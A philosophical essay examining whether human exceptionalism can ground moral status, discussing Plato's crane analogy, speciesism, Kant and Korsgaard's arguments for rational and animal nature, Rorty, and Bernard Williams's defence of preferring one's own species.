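# Human exceptionalism as a ground for moral status, and the problem of interested judges

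## What moral status is, and two questions about who has it

Human exceptionalism is the view that humans, and no other known beings, have full moral status, which is the strongest claim to protection that morality recognises, especially against being killed or used for other people's ends. Most people hold a similar view, usually without naming it. Critics object that this special status rests only on humans' belief that they are special. They also object that groups with something to gain have repeatedly decided who counts morally, often in their own favour. A passage Plato wrote in the fourth century BC contains early forms of both objections.

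In Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), a visitor from Elea, called the Stranger, and Young Socrates, a namesake of the philosopher, try to define the art of ruling. They repeatedly divide a broad class in two and keep the half that contains what they are looking for. When they reach the art of tending herds, the Stranger asks how to divide it, and Young Socrates immediately proposes the care of men and the care of beasts. The Stranger praises his courage but rejects the division. He says Young Socrates has removed one small part and treated everything left over as a single class merely because he has a single name for it. If some other animal could think, as cranes seem to, and also gave names, it might "in its pride of self" put cranes in one class and all other animals, including humans, in another, which it might well call "beasts".

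A moment earlier, the Stranger makes the same objection to a division of humankind. He says most people in Greece separate Greeks from everyone else and call everyone else barbarians, although these other peoples are countless and have no common blood or language. He compares this to separating the number ten thousand from all other numbers and treating the rest as one class. He thinks it would be better to divide numbers into odd and even, and humankind into male and female. John Proios, in *Division and Proto-Racialism in the Statesman*, argues that in both the crane's division and the Greek one, someone with a high opinion of his own kind's intelligence mistakes that opinion for a boundary in nature. The Greek division mattered in practice because Athenians thought of barbarians as typical slaves.

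How much Plato meant by this is uncertain. In his introduction to the *Statesman*, the Victorian translator Benjamin Jowett saw political as well as logical insight in the passage. But the Stranger is discussing how to sort things into classes, and he never asks how anyone should treat cranes or Phrygians. Carlo Delle Donne (2021), in *Tackling Conventions*, reports that scholars disagree about whether Plato held the view on barbarians himself or only wanted an example of a bad division, and Proios argues that the Stranger later brings natural hierarchy back into the city in another form. Whatever Plato meant, the crane reasons just as Young Socrates does. Anyone who dismisses the crane's division but keeps the human one has to explain what makes the human one better, and it isn't enough to say that we are the ones drawing it, because the crane could say the same.

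### The terms

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which gives others reasons to treat it in certain ways. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, by Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, an animal that suffers has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Under David DeGrazia's definition, which appears in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations are based at least partly on those interests.

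The last part matters most, as an example from Immanuel Kant shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, revised by Lori Gruen and Susana Monsó in 2024, retells his example of a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to serve him. In Kant's view, the man violates no duty to the dog, but he damages his own humanity and makes himself harder towards people. Kant therefore recognises obligations regarding the dog but gives it no moral status, because they exist for the sake of humans.

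Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, and everyone who has it has it equally. Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe its core as a very strong presumption against interference, which includes killing a being, experimenting on it and making it suffer. The presumption holds even when killing one person would save several others. Some considerations, such as the pleasure somebody would take in killing a person, carry no weight. Saving a very large number of lives might override the presumption, but there would still be reason for deep regret. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid beings with full status and to treat them fairly, whereas a farmer sharing out feed among his cows need not be fair to each cow. On what Jaworska and Tannenbaum call the commonsense view, infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full status and most animals do not, though philosophers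 have found it very hard to explain why the line should fall there.

We can have a stronger reason to save one individual than another even if both have the same moral status. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. On their views, we have much more reason to save a person than a rabbit, but that could be entirely because the person would lose more by dying.

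Moral agents can act rightly or wrongly, and moral patients can be wronged. A being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. A newborn baby, for example, has moral claims but cannot recognise them. As Gruen and Monsó point out, this is why people are mistaken when they reason, as they often do, that only humans can have moral claims because only humans can recognise them. A criterion of moral status is the property or relation that supposedly gives a being its status. Candidates include reason, being human, and sentience, which is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, favoured sentience in 1789 when he asked of animals, "Can they suffer?"

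Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist at an Oxford hospital, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 and used it in a leaflet. In *Speciesism*, he explains that he wanted a parallel with racism and sexism, and that in its restricted sense the word means treating the difference of species as if it were a justification in itself. Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species, a phrase quoted in the online profile *Peter Singer*.

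Calling speciesism a "prejudice" already implies that it is wrong. Oscar Horta goes further and defines it as unjustified unfavourable treatment or consideration. This makes speciesism wrong by definition, so the whole argument is then about which treatment is unjustified. The word can also be used neutrally, to mean giving beings' interests different weight because of their species. Someone who uses it this way can still either condemn or defend the practice.

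Speciesism in this sense also differs from a belief about moral status. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, François Jaquet (2025) illustrates the difference with Buck, a white man who treats white people better because he disrespects black people. Buck has never thought about anyone's moral status, but he is plainly a racist. By the same reasoning, a person can discount the interests of pigs without holding any theory of human superiority. Refuting human exceptionalism might not change how such a person acts.

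In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer bases his objection to speciesism on the principle of equal consideration of interests. The principle requires us to give the interests of every being that an action affects the same weight as the similar interests of any other being. This need not mean treating every being the same way, because the treatment a being's interests call for depends on what the being is like.

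### Unique abilities and unique status

Defenders of human exceptionalism often move, without acknowledging the step, from the factual claim that humans have abilities no other animal has to the moral claim that humans have a unique status. In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, Carrie Figdor uses the term "humanists" for philosophers who assign all humans the highest moral status on the basis of uniquely superior cognitive abilities. Their argument also needs the premise that abilities of this kind confer moral status.

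The main difficulty in basing moral status on a uniquely human ability is showing why that ability matters morally. Gruen and Monsó list activities that people have put forward as distinctively human, including using language, thinking abstractly, developing family ties, having sex for pleasure and starting wars. They report that none of these is uncontroversially unique to humans. But even if only humans started wars, hardly anyone would conclude that humans deserve more protection than other animals. The ability has to matter morally, and if it does, it presumably matters in anyone who has it.

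*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* discusses McMahan's imaginary "superchimp", which tests this. A chimpanzee acquires, perhaps through gene editing, the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. It seems the chimpanzee should now have the same moral status as the child. The child has lost nothing, even though another kind of creature now has the same abilities.

A defence of special human status that appeals to abilities therefore depends on which other beings exist and what they can do, so a discovery about animals could undermine it. A defence that appeals simply to being human avoids this problem, but its supporters have to explain why species membership should matter at all.

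The gap between fact and value is also a problem for critics of human exceptionalism. Ryder argued that scientists since Darwin have recognised no "magical" essential difference between humans and other animals, and concluded that all sentient animals should have a similar moral status. Continuity between species does not establish this on its own. A difference of degree can still be large, and critics need a separate argument that status depends on sentience and not on reason, which also comes in degrees.

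### Human-made and human-favouring criteria

Humans proposed every criterion that philosophers debate, worded it in human concepts, and will be the ones to apply it. This is unavoidable, and it is equally true of sentience, reason and being human, so it gives no reason to choose one criterion over another. Tim Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, accepts that any ethics will be human-centred to some extent and argues that the real defects are better understood as speciesism and human chauvinism.

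Using human criteria need not mean favouring humans. The metre is a human invention, but giraffes still measure taller than people. Sentience is a human criterion, and a pig meets it as well as a person does. When Young Socrates asks how to guard against the crane's error, Plato's Stranger advises him to avoid dividing the whole class of living beings all at once. The two continue classifying, using humbler distinctions such as tame and wild, or horned and hornless. These distinctions end up placing humans beside the pig, which amuses the Stranger but also confirms for him that his method does not favour the noble.

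A criterion for moral status can favour humans openly, as "being human" does, or by its effects. If the criterion is reason, a crane that reasoned well enough would qualify, but if the required level is high enough, every known being that reaches it is human. This second kind of favouritism is harder to judge, since people may have chosen reason because it matters morally, because they have it, or for both reasons.

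Even the word "full" is somewhat suspect, because it suggests that no moral status could be higher than that of ordinary adult humans. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* treats beings with a higher status than ours as a real possibility, and adds that our difficulty in imagining them is no evidence that they cannot exist.

None of this makes a human-favouring criterion false. Humans might really have a special status, in which case the correct criterion would favour them.

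### Grounds and judges

The first question is what could ground a special moral status for humans. Arguments about reason, sentience and species membership bear on it. The second is what follows if the people who decide who has moral status have a stake in the answer. Here the relevant evidence is about what the people who choose and apply the criterion stood to gain, whom they listened to, and whether they changed the rules.

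An interested judge is a person or group that decides who has moral status and gains or loses by the decision. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* recounts that in many slave-owning societies, free people assumed that enslaved people had a lesser moral status, and this assumption seemed to justify the difference in their legal rights. Humans are the only judges of animals' moral status, with no uninvolved party to decide instead, and most humans eat animals or benefit from experiments on them.

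Worries about judges can also favor treating humans as special. Jaworska and Tannenbaum consider the fear that, if people stopped treating every human being as having full status, they would each set the required level of ability differently and end up mistreating vulnerable people who do have full status, such as drug convicts. Someone with that fear might keep "being human" as the working rule because it is stable and hard to misinterpret. Jaworska and Tannenbaum rightly insist that this would only be a reason to treat all humans as if they had full status. Such a safeguard against bad judges doesn't settle what grounds moral status.

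Even when a criterion for moral status is correct, the people applying it may have an interest in the result. Suppose that sentience is the correct criterion, and that a government lets lobster wholesalers decide whether lobsters are sentient. The wholesalers may reach the right answer, but they would lose money by finding that lobsters can suffer, which is reason enough for someone else to check their work. Proving that they were biased would still not settle whether lobsters feel pain.

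## Whether believing oneself special can ground moral status

In the second century the Greek philosopher Celsus compared Jews and Christians to frogs holding a council in a marsh, and to worms in a dunghill arguing about which of them were the worst sinners. The worms believe that they rank immediately after God, that they resemble him, and that the earth, water, air and stars exist for their sake. The passage survives because Origen quoted it a few decades later in *Contra Celsum* to answer it. Origen protested that sinful Jews and Christians were no more like worms than sinners of other nations. But Celsus was criticizing humans in general as well. Origen also reports his claim that the world was no more made for man than for lions, eagles or dolphins.

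In the sixteenth century, Michel de Montaigne imagined a goose making a similar speech in his *Apology for Raymond Sebond*. The goose concludes that it is nature's darling because it has the earth to walk on, the sun to light it, and man to house it and grow its grain. It admits that man eats geese, but replies that he also eats his fellow men, and that geese eat the worms that eat him. Montaigne adds that a crane could say as much with greater confidence, since it can fly freely.

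Neither the worms nor the goose imagine that believing in their importance makes them important. They think they have noticed a fact about the universe. A modern critic can go further and argue that, in the human case, there is nothing except the belief:

1. Humans treat one another ethically because they believe that humans are special.
2. Nothing apart from this belief supports humans' special moral status.
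3. Any other group that believed the same about itself, and had enough power to act on the belief, could claim the same status.
4. Therefore, special moral status goes to whoever has a high opinion of themselves and the power to impose it.

A critic who argues this way usually wants us to find the conclusion intolerable and decide that the human claim is no better than the worms'. But premise 1 is about causes and premise 2 is about justification, so evidence for premise 1 can't establish premise 2. The conclusion is also ambiguous. If it means that powerful groups with a high opinion of themselves are usually treated well, it is often true. If it means that they ought to be, power is irrelevant, because a weak group with the same belief would have an equally good claim even though it couldn't enforce it.

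Premise 2 is the hardest to establish. The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics argues for part of it. It objects that people who say only humans have intrinsic worth, and that only beings with intrinsic worth deserve respect, are assuming what they set out to prove. Unlike a being's anatomy or ability to run, its intrinsic worth can't be checked. This objection is fair against anyone who appeals to "intrinsic worth" without explaining it further. But demanding that every moral premise be checkable is too strong. One of Animal Ethics' own examples of a moral argument begins with the premise that we should not kill sentient beings for pleasure, which nobody can verify by observation either. The objection also doesn't rule out better candidates than intrinsic worth, such as reason or moral agency.

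Believing oneself special could be connected with moral status in several ways. The belief might merely cause people to protect humans. It might create the status, as accepting banknotes makes them money. Or Kant might be right that every rational being must regard itself as an end, and that this commits it to regarding other rational beings the same way.

### The belief as a cause

*Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* by the American philosopher Richard Rorty (2010), first presented as a lecture in 1993, begins with the journalist David Rieff's reports from the war in Bosnia. Rieff wrote that the Serbs no longer saw Muslims as human, and described a guard driving a van over prisoners who lay on the ground awaiting interrogation. According to Fernandes, in *Richard Rorty On Rights*, Rorty claimed in the lecture that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting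 them, and that we should concentrate on "sentimental education" instead. By this he meant using novels, journalism and other stories to get people to count more strangers as people like themselves.

Even if Rorty is right about what works, Premise 1 needs correcting, because the guard may have been quite sure that humans are special. On Rieff's account, he didn't count his prisoners as human. On this view, people are protected when others include them in "us", and a high opinion of humanity does not guarantee that.

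Even the corrected premise would only explain why people protect humans. Parents feed a baby because they love it, but its hunger would be a reason to feed it even if they didn't. Turning the causal claim into a criticism would require a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes had no connection with its truth. Sympathy makes this difficult, because if people came to believe that strangers matter by learning how much the strangers were suffering, the cause of the belief seems quite relevant to its truth.

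Rorty thought the search for a deeper ground was a waste of time, and he was willing to accept some uncomfortable results. In an earlier essay, he considers a child found wandering in the woods, the last survivor of a nation whose enemies slaughtered its people and destroyed its temples and books. An objector says that on his view she has no share in human dignity. Rorty accepts this but denies that we may therefore treat her like an animal, because our community has a tradition, partly Jewish and Christian, of taking in such strangers and restoring their dignity.

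On this view, the child is lucky that the people who found her had such a tradition. If they had lacked it and left her there, Rorty could call them cruel by his own community's standards, but he could not say that she had a claim on them which they had failed to recognise, though most of us think she did.

### The belief as the source of the status

Believing oneself special might create moral status, since belief does create some other statuses. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and a captain is captain because the team treats her as captain. It is unclear whether moral status could work the same way.

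In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. We can ask the same about human status. If humans believe in their special status because they have it, something else gives them that status, and premise 2 is false. If they have it because they believe in it, the first people to believe in it had no good reason to and were wrong until enough others agreed.

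Money can depend on people's belief in it because it only has to work among the people who use it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons that make up a being's moral status apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. A Martian has no reason to accept our banknotes, and if our moral status also depended on our belief in it, the Martian would have no reason to respect that either.

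A girl whose masters raise her to think she is worthless may sincerely believe them. If each person's status depends on her own belief, the masters have removed hers by their teaching, and nothing they do to her afterwards can wrong her. A defender of the view could reply that status depends on humanity's belief rather than the girl's. But that protects her only while enough people include her among those they believe special, and in a society that keeps slaves they may not.

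A newborn baby has no beliefs about its own importance, so its status would also have to come from what adults believe. But adults' regard for babies is not self-regard. If one being's belief can give status to another, adults could confer it on pigs or withhold it from babies, and the theory gives them no guidance on which to do. The usefulness of caring for babies wouldn't solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Joel Feinberg's suggestion that babies who receive too little tenderness may grow up to mistreat us. Like Kant's reason for sparing the old dog, this is a reason to treat babies well for other people's sake.

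The remaining difficulty is that another group might hold the same belief about itself. Suppose that humans and Martians each believe they rank above every other kind of being. If believing in one's own supremacy makes it real, then humans and Martians each rank above the other absolutely. This is impossible, so the theory implies a contradiction. The objection holds even if there are no Martians, because the theory is supposed to explain what creates moral status wherever it exists.

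Perhaps the belief creates supreme status only for the more powerful side. If the two sides are equally strong, either the contradiction returns or neither species is supreme. If the Martians are weaker now but build better weapons next year, the ranking reverses, although nothing has changed that a victim on either side would think relevant. Celsus had already challenged this sort of argument. To people who called themselves lords of the animals because they hunted and ate them, he replied that animals hunt and eat people too, without nets, weapons, dogs or assistants. The Christian answer was that humans have understanding, which is a far better aid than any weapon. Unless understanding matters for some other reason, this answer still only addresses who would win.

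One can avoid the contradiction by saying only that humans are supreme *to humans* and Martians supreme *to Martians*. Both claims can be true, just as two parents can each have a child who matters more to them than anyone else does. But suppose a Martian is about to experiment on a human, who protests that humans are supreme to humans. The Martian can agree, but the protest gives it no reason to stop, and the human can't accuse it of misjudging what humans are worth. Humans may still have good reasons to favour one another, but being supreme only to themselves doesn't give them a status that others have to respect.

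The claim to supremacy causes the contradiction. Humans and Martians could each believe they have full moral status, and both could be right.

### Kant's argument

Kant's argument is compatible with the idea that believing oneself special can ground moral status. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:428–29), he claims that rational nature exists as an end in itself, meaning that nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means. He says that every human being necessarily thinks of his own existence in this way. So far this is only a "subjective principle". But every other rational being thinks of its existence in the same way, and on the same rational ground, so Kant concludes that the principle is also objective.

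In *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture on Kant's ethics and animals, Christine Korsgaard (2004) sets out the steps of this argument. Imagine a woman who wants to learn the cello. Because she is rational, she can ask whether her wish is a good reason to practise, and she will go ahead only if she thinks practising is worth doing. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, playing the cello has no value prior to anyone's interest in it, and we take things to be valuable because we desire them. So if she thinks practising is worthwhile, she must think her own interest in it is enough to make it so, which means she treats herself as someone who matters. She also expects other people to respect her project and perhaps to help with it. If she can make this demand because she is a being who acts for reasons, so can every other such being.

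Korsgaard's view is much closer to the view that belief creates status than it first appears. She accepts that value is "a human creation" and that we confer the status of ends in themselves on ourselves. The question from the *Euthyphro* therefore applies to her view, in the form of whether we value ourselves because we have value or have value because we value ourselves. Money also has value because people treat it as valuable, but we could give up banknotes, whereas Korsgaard thinks that someone who refused to regard herself as having value would have no reason to do anything at all.

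A critic could accept this and still say it shows only what we have to assume. An explorer might be unable to keep walking without assuming there is water ahead, even if there is none. Korsgaard replies that value, unlike water, isn't something we can be right or wrong about before we start valuing things. She rejects the alternative, that humans simply have intrinsic value, partly because she doubts that any argument can get from value to obligation. Her reply will probably not satisfy someone who thinks agony would be bad even if no one had ever made a moral law against it. The step to other people is also open to doubt, since the cellist might consider her practice worth *her* time without supposing it gives anyone else a reason to do anything.

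The girl who thinks she is worthless is less of a problem, because Kant's claim is about what she takes for granted when she acts, whatever her opinion of herself. If she gets thirsty and decides to drink, she treats her thirst as a reason. The case is harder if she drinks only to stay fit for her master's work. Korsgaard could still say that the girl relies on her own judgement about what to do, and so gives her own mind an authority she denies having.

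Babies remain a difficulty because they don't yet act for reasons. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her later book, Korsgaard (2022) answers that infancy is a stage in the life of a rational being and that an infant is not a separate kind of being.

Rival groups are not a problem for Kant, because Martians who act for reasons would be ends in themselves just as humans are. But this means that his argument, if it works, establishes a status for rational beings and not specifically for humans. Korsgaard believes that humans are the only rational animals in Kant's sense, but she treats this as an empirical question and allows that there may be others.

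### Extending the argument to animals

Kant classed animals among the things that we may use as means. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, he imagines the first man telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use and not for its own. At that moment, according to Kant, man stopped regarding animals as fellow creatures and realised that he must treat other humans as equals. Korsgaard chooses the translation "pelt" over "fleece" because a sheep could easily share its fleece. The man's reasoning is hard to distinguish from that of Montaigne's goose, although the man has the power to take what he claims.

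Korsgaard argues that Kant confused making moral laws with being protected by them. Only rational beings can make moral laws, but laws often protect those who did not make them. She imagines a state where only men can vote and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. A woman there cannot make laws, but if a man tries to silence her, she can invoke the free speech law against him.

It matters what people are valuing when they value themselves. When someone demands that others not torture or hunt her, she is defending her ability to make choices, but she also objects because torture would be bad for the animal she is. In the *Précis*, Korsgaard distinguishes an active and a passive side of regarding oneself as an end. On the active side, we see ourselves as able to make laws for ourselves and others through our choices. On the passive side, we see ourselves as creatures whose good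 is worth pursuing, simply because things can be good or bad for us. Things can also be good or bad for other animals, so she concludes that we must treat their good as valuable too. This reasoning would cover babies without any argument about stages of life, but it would cover lambs on the same grounds.

When Korsgaard gave the lecture, an audience member objected that her argument shows only that we must value the animal nature of *rational* beings. She answered that anyone who said this would be lying or deceiving himself. She compared him to a white man who claims to value his freedom only as the freedom of white men. If a genetic test showed that he was a black woman, he would have to agree that his freedom didn't matter, and she does not believe that he would mean it. She also took up the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion to imagine that you are about to lose your reason permanently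 and can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. She asked whether you could really say that the torture won't matter.

Almost nobody could, and this is good evidence that we don't object to pain only because it interferes with our reasoning. It is weaker evidence about animals that never had reason. In the same lecture, Korsgaard counts people with dementia as rational beings whose reason no longer functions. By that standard, the person in Gibbard's example would still be a rational being during the torture, and the objector was already prepared to value the animal nature of rational beings. To test whether we also object to pain in a being that isn't rational, you would have to imagine turning into a sheep, and it is unclear whether the sheep would be you.

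An objector might instead say that his pain matters to him just because it is his. Korsgaard points out that this would give other people no reason to care about it, so it would eliminate duties to humans along with duties to animals. She seems right, since someone who wants to make claims on others has to appeal to something they could share. But Korsgaard still needs to show that having a good of one's own is enough, without also having reason.

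Korsgaard's argument may also extend further than most people would like. Plants maintain themselves, and water is good for them, although nothing suggests that they experience it as good. Korsgaard admits she is tempted to think that we owe something even to plants, and says she wouldn't take this to show that her view is absurd.

### More important to whom?

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard gives a separate argument against the claim that humans matter more than animals. She asks whether humans are supposed to be more important to the universe, to God or to ourselves. She holds that importance is always "tethered", meaning that nothing can be important without being important to someone, or good without being good for someone.

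Something could still be absolutely good if it were good from everyone's point of view. But for humans to be absolutely more important than sheep, human good would have to matter more than the sheep's own good even from the sheep's point of view. Korsgaard thinks only a theory on which human good is the purpose of the whole world could make this remotely plausible. Celsus's worms held a theory of this kind about themselves. She thinks that being more important to God wouldn't be enough unless someone could also explain why what is important to God is important absolutely.

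Defenders of human superiority have some reason to reject the idea that importance is tethered, meaning that whatever is important must be important to someone. As Korsgaard acknowledges, if this idea is true, we cannot add up what is good for different individuals, since what is good for me plus what is good for you may not be good for anyone. We also cannot say which of two outcomes is better when they benefit different creatures. Someone who is confident that five deaths are worse than one could reasonably take this as evidence against her premise.

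The premise doesn't establish that animals are equally important, either. Korsgaard objects that the claim that humans matter more makes almost no sense, and by the same reasoning it makes little sense to say that a human and a sheep matter equally. Her case for duties to animals has to rest on her argument about what we value in ourselves. She explains why we would save a person before an animal by saying that some things may be better or worse for creatures with more unified selves.

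Korsgaard thinks that humans can still be more important to humans, but that caring more about someone justifies only a limited partiality. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that humans' importance to us was enough to justify preferring our own species.

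## Bernard Williams's defence of preferring one's own species

Williams set out this view in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death in 2003. Critics of speciesism say that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams answers that they misunderstand what people claim when they prefer humans, and that the critics' own position relies on an idea they would be embarrassed to hold.

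Williams denies that there is a cosmic scale of importance, because the universe has no point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Renaissance writers who celebrated the dignity of man placed humans high on such a scale. Luther thought humans wretchedly fallen, but he too assumed that their condition mattered in the scheme of things. Williams suspects that even Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how small the earth is and how vast space is, was still using the scale and giving humans a very low score.

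Williams and Korsgaard both reject absolute importance, but Korsgaard uses the point against people who rank humans above animals, while Williams uses it to defend them. If nothing matters to the universe, someone who puts humans first may mean only that humans matter more *to us*. Williams finds this unsurprising, since everyone taking part in the discussion is human.

### "It's a human being" as a reason

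A critic will still ask why humans should matter more to us, since "she's one of us" sounds no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that looking for a further reason is futile.

Williams questions whether humans' language, literature and technology can explain why we may eat cows but not people. One could answer that a world with literature is simply better, but that brings back the cosmic scale, and humans wouldn't obviously rank highest on it. Williams thinks the variety of insects is as amazing as anything in evolution. One could also answer that we care about literature. But we also care about human beings, and caring about literature is no better a reason than caring about them. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking what those inside are able to do.

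A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, challenges both parts of this. The first objection is that we might not send everything if we heard that the human in the building was in a permanent vegetative state. The second is that someone who values complex culture can apply the same standard to animals and may find that some meet it, whereas no animal can meet the standard of being human. The notes are right that these two kinds of reason work differently, but Williams could accept that and still say both start from something people happen to care about.

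### The ideal observer

Singer wouldn't appeal to literature anyway, because he is a utilitarian who, on Williams's rough description, thinks suffering is the only thing that ultimately matters. To explain why our sympathies should extend to all suffering, many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer. Roderick Firth described one version in 1952 as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version Williams discusses, the observer is benevolent and takes on all the suffering in the world equally. We correct our narrower sympathies by asking what the observer would want.

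Williams thinks this observer resembles a slimmed-down God, and suspects that the observer brings back the cosmic point of view. He also doubts that utilitarians have properly imagined the observer's situation. He thinks that taking on all the pain every creature is feeling, even for a few seconds, would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet.

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Both reply that the observer would be aware of happiness as well as suffering, so there is little reason to expect him to destroy everything. Grau thinks they have missed the point. He compares the case to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to create a happy world if doing so requires torturing one child. Grau suggests that a sane and decent person who really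 took on all that suffering would get little consolation from the pleasures.

That may be true of a person, but an observer needn't feel a pain in order to count it. A doctor deciding which patient to treat first has to know how much each of them is suffering, and she would probably decide worse if she felt it all herself. Williams could answer that without the vividness, nothing explains why a stranger's pain should move us as our own does. But knowing about the pain can partly explain this too.

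The charge that utilitarians rely on a cosmic viewpoint is also weak. According to The New York Review of Books, Singer believes that ethics requires us to take up "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but he treats it as a metaphor for the human capacity for equal concern. A simpler reply, in the teaching notes, is that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view, as Williams is. They can start from the premise that suffering is bad without any observer to confirm it.

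Grau almost concedes this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Williams can only point out that such a person's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's. If so, this part of the lecture leaves the dispute unresolved, since people can either prefer humans or reject that preference without being confused about the universe.

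### The alien visitors

Williams ends the lecture by imagining visitors from space. If they came to destroy us, he thinks the ethics would be easy and we would defend ourselves. He is more interested in visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a banner like "Defend humanity".

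Everyone would understand the banner, and Williams takes this to show that loyalty to one's species is an ethical concept we already have, and that we use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We don't normally need to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

In a harder version of the case, Williams supposes that the visitors know our history well and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. A person who accepts only principles that humans and aliens could share might have to agree with them, and she couldn't be sure that any reluctance she felt wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is which side you are on.

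Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right, and Grau quotes this with some admiration for its candour. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing us, but says that if there were none, we should reject the instinct to stand by our species. Savulescu replies that self-interest might justify resisting even if morality didn't. Grau fairly objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people with universal moral principles could justify resistance by those principles.

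Many opponents of speciesism could resist the visitors, because someone can reject speciesism and also believe that killing any person for the benefit of others wrongs that person. She would defend the visitors just as firmly if humans were planning to remove them. Williams's story is therefore a much bigger problem for utilitarians than for people who believe in rights. A believer in rights could also give the visitors her reason for resisting, whereas "defend humanity" may rally other humans but gives an alien no reason to stop.

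### The comparison with racism

Racists have also favoured people for being "one of us", and Williams's answer to this objection is partly historical. Few racists or sexists, he says, thought that race or sex was reason enough on its own. At first they discriminated without needing to explain themselves to like-minded companions. When they did have to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were weaker in intellect or character. These false claims helped to sustain the discrimination. People who prefer humans say so openly and don't seem to need a further claim to justify it. Williams admits that, despite this difference, their preference could still be a prejudice.

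Savulescu objects that the difference is an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason just as Williams treats being human as one. Grau replies, correctly, that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. Yet if Savulescu's imaginary racist gave up every false belief about intelligence and simply said that he prefers his own kind, he would be more honest, but his racism would be no more acceptable. So the absence of a further reason can't be what makes the preference for humans acceptable.

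Williams also points out that with animals, the only question is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about his relations with black people is already prejudiced, because they can answer him. This identifies something wrong with racism that has no counterpart in our dealings with cows. But the distinction now rests on the ability to answer, which newborn babies also lack.

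Whether the preference is a prejudice depends partly on what a prejudice is. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that prejudiced people hold a belief on evidence they would normally find inadequate. On this view, someone who generally trusts her moral intuitions, and has the intuition that humans count more, isn't prejudiced. The paper also argues that philosophers who are equally able, informed and sincere disagree about speciesism, so neither side can reasonably accuse the other of the irrationality, disregard for evidence and bad intentions that mark a prejudice. But the paper claims only that these three faults together are sufficient to make a belief prejudiced, so a belief might be prejudiced without them. The philosophers on both sides are also all human, so they could be equals and still share a bias.

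### Whether species membership is arbitrary

Savulescu says at least six times, by Grau's count, that species membership is arbitrary. He takes it to be a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and he thinks neither matters morally in itself. He imagines us discovering that half of the human population is silicon-based. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species can't be what we care about.

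Grau answers that Savulescu uses the wrong concept. Williams needs the everyday concept of a human being, which is much older than genetics and already carries moral weight. Silicon people who had lived among us all along would fall under it. Williams's remarks on abortion fit this reading fairly well. He denies that a fertilised egg is already a human being and recalls the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

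The American philosopher Cora Diamond also thinks that critics such as Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams, and she connects the lecture with his wider criticism of moral theory. Grau uses one of her observations to answer Savulescu, who says that we really value the characteristics that make someone a person. As evidence, Savulescu points out that we disconnect the feeding tubes of people in a persistent vegetative state. Diamond observes that we don't eat our dead. The dead can no longer reason or feel, so it seems to matter to us that they were human.

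The example is good evidence that we care about being human as such. It is weaker evidence about what we may do to animals, because we can respect the dead without harming anyone. The everyday concept is also weaker than the genetic one in one way, because its limits depend on how people respond to one another. The guard in Bosnia whom Rorty described could have known that his prisoners were genetically human and still not have counted them as human.

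### Loyalty and harm

Williams says we have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals, and he does not license cruelty to them. He notes that the dictionary definition of "humane" includes compassion for "the lower animals". He grants that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies, though he thinks they condemn those policies within the wrong framework. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

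In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his years as Williams's doctoral student, McMahan is much more critical of the lecture. He recalls that Williams always disparaged vegetarians, and McMahan assumed he must have good arguments for eating meat. When McMahan finally read the lecture, he took it to contain those arguments and was disappointed. The lecture doesn't set out to defend eating meat, so he partly misreads it. But his objections show how little support loyalty could give such a defence.

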